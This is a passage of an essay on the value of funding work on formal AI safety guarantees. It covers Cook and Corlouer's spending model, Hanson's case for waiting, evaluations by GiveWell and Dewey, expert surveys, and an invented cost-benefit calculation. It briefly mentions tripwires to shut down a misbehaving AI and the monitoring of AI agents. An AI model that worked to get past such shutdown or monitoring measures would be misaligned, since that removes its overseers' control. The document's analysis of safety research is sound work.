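Funders can also invest their money and spend it later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a funder who divides spending between research and influence over AI developers. They concluded that funders concerned about AI should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. The highest recommended rate was for the case where AI would probably arrive by 2030 and be hard to make safe. If AI was equally hard to make safe but would probably arrive around 2050, the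 best rate was about 5 or 6%.

The model also gives estimates of marginal value. A funder with $4 billion, roughly what donors had committed to AI risk at the time, had about a 32% chance of success after some discounting for other disasters. An extra $400 million raised this by 1.5 percentage points, or about $270 million a point. Increasing the total to $40 billion raised the chance to 67%, an average of about $1 billion a point. These estimates depend on many guesses, but they show how much less each extra dollar achieves as the total grows.

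Surprisingly, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend faster both if research is easy to divide among many people and if it has to happen in sequence. They planned to investigate the second finding, so it is weak support for starting work on guarantees early.

Saving money for later is a good plan only if the money will still be there. The paper named the FTX Foundation as one of the important funders, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt the next month.

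### Whether the work can wait for real systems

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most people should wait. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he compares advanced AI to firms, cities and nations, most of which are already more powerful than individuals and in a sense smarter. The public doesn't need to understand how each of them works, because law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control. AI builders also have reasons to be careful, since they could lose their investment and face claims for damages.

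Hanson therefore sees two main reasons for society to worry about AI in advance. One is "foom", a takeoff so sudden that one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within months. The other is a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he considers very hard and not obviously worth doing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he added that people will know more about the problem later, and that resources spent on it now could do good elsewhere.

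*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, points out that people can think the work is urgent without expecting a sudden takeoff. For example, they may believe that AI is already advanced enough to make safety research worthwhile. Paul Christiano held roughly this view.

Hanson's argument was strongest against work done decades or centuries before anyone needed it. Now that capable AI exists, his advice to wait for real systems is a reason to study the ones we have. His argument about incentives also has a gap, because a company can't lose more than it owns and so has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do a thousand times as much damage to the world. But he is right that keeping human control over the future is a more ambitious goal than avoiding extinction. Someone who doesn't share that ambition should value guarantees less.

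### What evaluators concluded

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute tried to calculate the value of work on AI risk. According to The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter was openly unimpressed, she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives it would affect at about 7 billion, which gives 490 million expected deaths. On one slide, she estimated that every $100 of funding would save about 800 lives.

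At that rate, $61 million would save all 490 million people. Safeguarded AI alone has received more than that, and the danger remains. The estimate was probably far too high, although the first few dollars could have been unusually valuable. Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also called the bargain robust. She later withdrew that claim and said her estimate was lower, though still high.

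GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, was more sceptical. In a conversation it published (GiveWell 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, hoped for safety tools such as hidden tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving AI. He admitted that they were hard to value because nobody knew when they would be needed. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

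In 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the Institute switched on an all-powerful AI without first testing its theory by experiment, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI was friendly. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

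Karnofsky expected AI to be a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. A sufficiently advanced tool could help people work out how to make AI safe, and make theoretical work done before it existed unnecessary. He was partly right, since AI now writes proofs that would have taken people decades. But companies have also built agents that act on their own, so he was wrong to expect AI to remain mostly a tool.

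He also rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough to justify funding the Institute even if its chance of success was tiny. Prominent people at the Institute agreed with him. The case for work on guarantees therefore needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of success, and can't rely on the size of the disaster alone.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reviewed MIRI's research in 2017. The research aimed at a complete theory of how an AI should reason and make decisions, which could be a foundation for guarantees. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

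Dewey gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI, if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after considering the alternatives, especially training AI to reason in ways that people approve of. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the theory, and he doubted that it would describe AI built like the systems of the time. That doubt has held up well, because today's most advanced systems come from the same broad methods.

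Even so, Dewey favoured some funding. Few others would pay for the research, and continuing it would give people a chance to find out if he was wrong. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of the review, also quotes the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, who argued that a field should explore many assumptions and that MIRI was relying on a combination no other group was exploring. This is a good argument for having a few people work on an unlikely idea, but it becomes weaker with each person who joins them.

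### Comparing safety with other good causes

Donors like GiveWell's also have to compare AI risk with problems such as poverty. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make preventing extinction now less valuable, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk. If the risk is 20%, people who survive this century can expect the value of five centuries, including this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% after this century, survivors can expect the value of 1,000 centuries, and the same cut is worth ten centuries, 200 times as much.

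Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. A lasting guarantee might make it fall that far, at least for AI, an advantage over protection that people have to keep renewing. But the argument matters less in a choice between proofs and tests that would reduce the same risk for the same length of time, because it changes the value of both equally.

### Surveys and budgets

Dewey's doubts concerned one organisation. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked a wider group of researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security on how much solving each problem would reduce severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered, and most rated only the few areas they knew well.

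Practical work ranked highest. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring AI agents also ranked near the top. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that two years is too short for some kinds of research. A theory that needs ten years would rank low in this survey even if it were the best use of those years. The samples were also tiny, and only three or four people rated the area that came first.

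For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. Formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance but was not among the six most cost-effective areas. The goal was the fairly modest one of building mechanisms that provably stop an AI from doing specific dangerous things, such as sending out data without permission. The paper disclosed that one author had co-founded a company that could benefit from interest in such mechanisms, and RAND, where several authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

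The experts are interested in small guarantees but not large ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says formal methods can't yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

Work on guarantees also receives much more money than it once did. According to Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was about $541,000. Safeguarded AI has about £17 million a year, roughly 40 times as much, and AI companies now pay for large verification projects too. Each extra dollar therefore probably achieves less, unless the new money has also made the work much more likely to succeed.

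### A worked comparison

The arguments about timing, crowding and adoption can be combined in one calculation. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a guarantee would remove 20 percentage points of risk, has a 5% chance of being ready in time, and would then have a 30% chance of being used. On average, it removes:

20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.3 points

If 100 researchers are working on it, that is 0.003 points each. Suppose 2,000 other safety researchers will together remove 5 points, or 0.0025 each. Work on the guarantee is then 20% better per person, even though it has only a 1.5% chance of succeeding.

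An average of 0.003 points is a chance of 3 in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is worth about 246,000 lives per researcher, compared with 205,000 for the other work. The chance is also too large for Karnofsky's objection to tiny chances to apply, since people wear seat belts against much smaller risks.

But small changes in the numbers are enough to reverse the ranking:

| Input | Starting value | Other work is better if this is |
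|---|---|---|
| **Risk that the guarantee would remove** | 20 points | Below 16.7 points |
| **Chance that it is ready in time** | 5% | Below 4.2% |
| **Chance that developers then use it** | 30% | Below 25% |
| **Researchers working on it** | 100 | Above 120 |
| **Risk that other work removes** | 5 points | Above 6 points |
| **Researchers doing other work** | 2,000 | Below 1,667 |

Nobody knows the chance of finishing the guarantee in time accurately enough to say whether it is above 4.2%. If it is 1%, each researcher working on the guarantee removes 0.0006 points, about a quarter as much as a researcher doing other work. If it is 20%, each removes 0.012 points, almost five times as much as a researcher doing other work. People who disagree about the deadline will therefore disagree about the best use of a career, even if they agree on everything else.

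The comparison also treats the two kinds of work as separate. If the other researchers remove 5 of the 20 points, the guarantee can remove only the remaining 15. Work on the guarantee is then worth 0.00225 points per researcher, less than the other work. Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to 10% for a similar reason.

Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figures rather than the averages. Suppose another 100 researchers would raise the guarantee's chance of being in time from 5% to 7%. Each would add 0.0012 points, less than half the average of the first 100. Suppose also that another 2,000 people doing other safety work would remove only one more point, or 0.0005 each. A newcomer should then work on the guarantee, even if the first 2,000 people doing other safety work had achieved more per person than the first 100 working on the guarantee.

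### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Research on guarantees can be useful even if nobody completes one. Suppose the 100 researchers also produce verified software that removes 0.1 points of risk whether or not the guarantee arrives. Their total rises to 0.4 points, or 0.004 per researcher, and their work would match the other work even if the guarantee had only a 2.5% chance of arriving in time. If the software removed 0.25 points, their work would match the other work with no chance of a guarantee.

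Such by-products can last a long time. The proof of seL4 is much older than today's AI agents and is still useful. Ord's worry about nearsightedness applied less to this work, because people need secure software whatever form advanced AI takes.

By-products count only if nobody else would have produced them. AI companies already verify software, and if they would have done 80% of this work anyway, the 0.1 points shrink to 0.02. Verification tools can also do harm. If AI companies use them to train more capable models, as Dalrymple expects, and this brings the deadline forward enough to add 0.1 points of risk, the added risk cancels the original benefit.

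Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing work that companies have little reason to pay for. A company might verify its own messaging app without outside help, but is less likely to verify the old software that controls a small town's waterworks.
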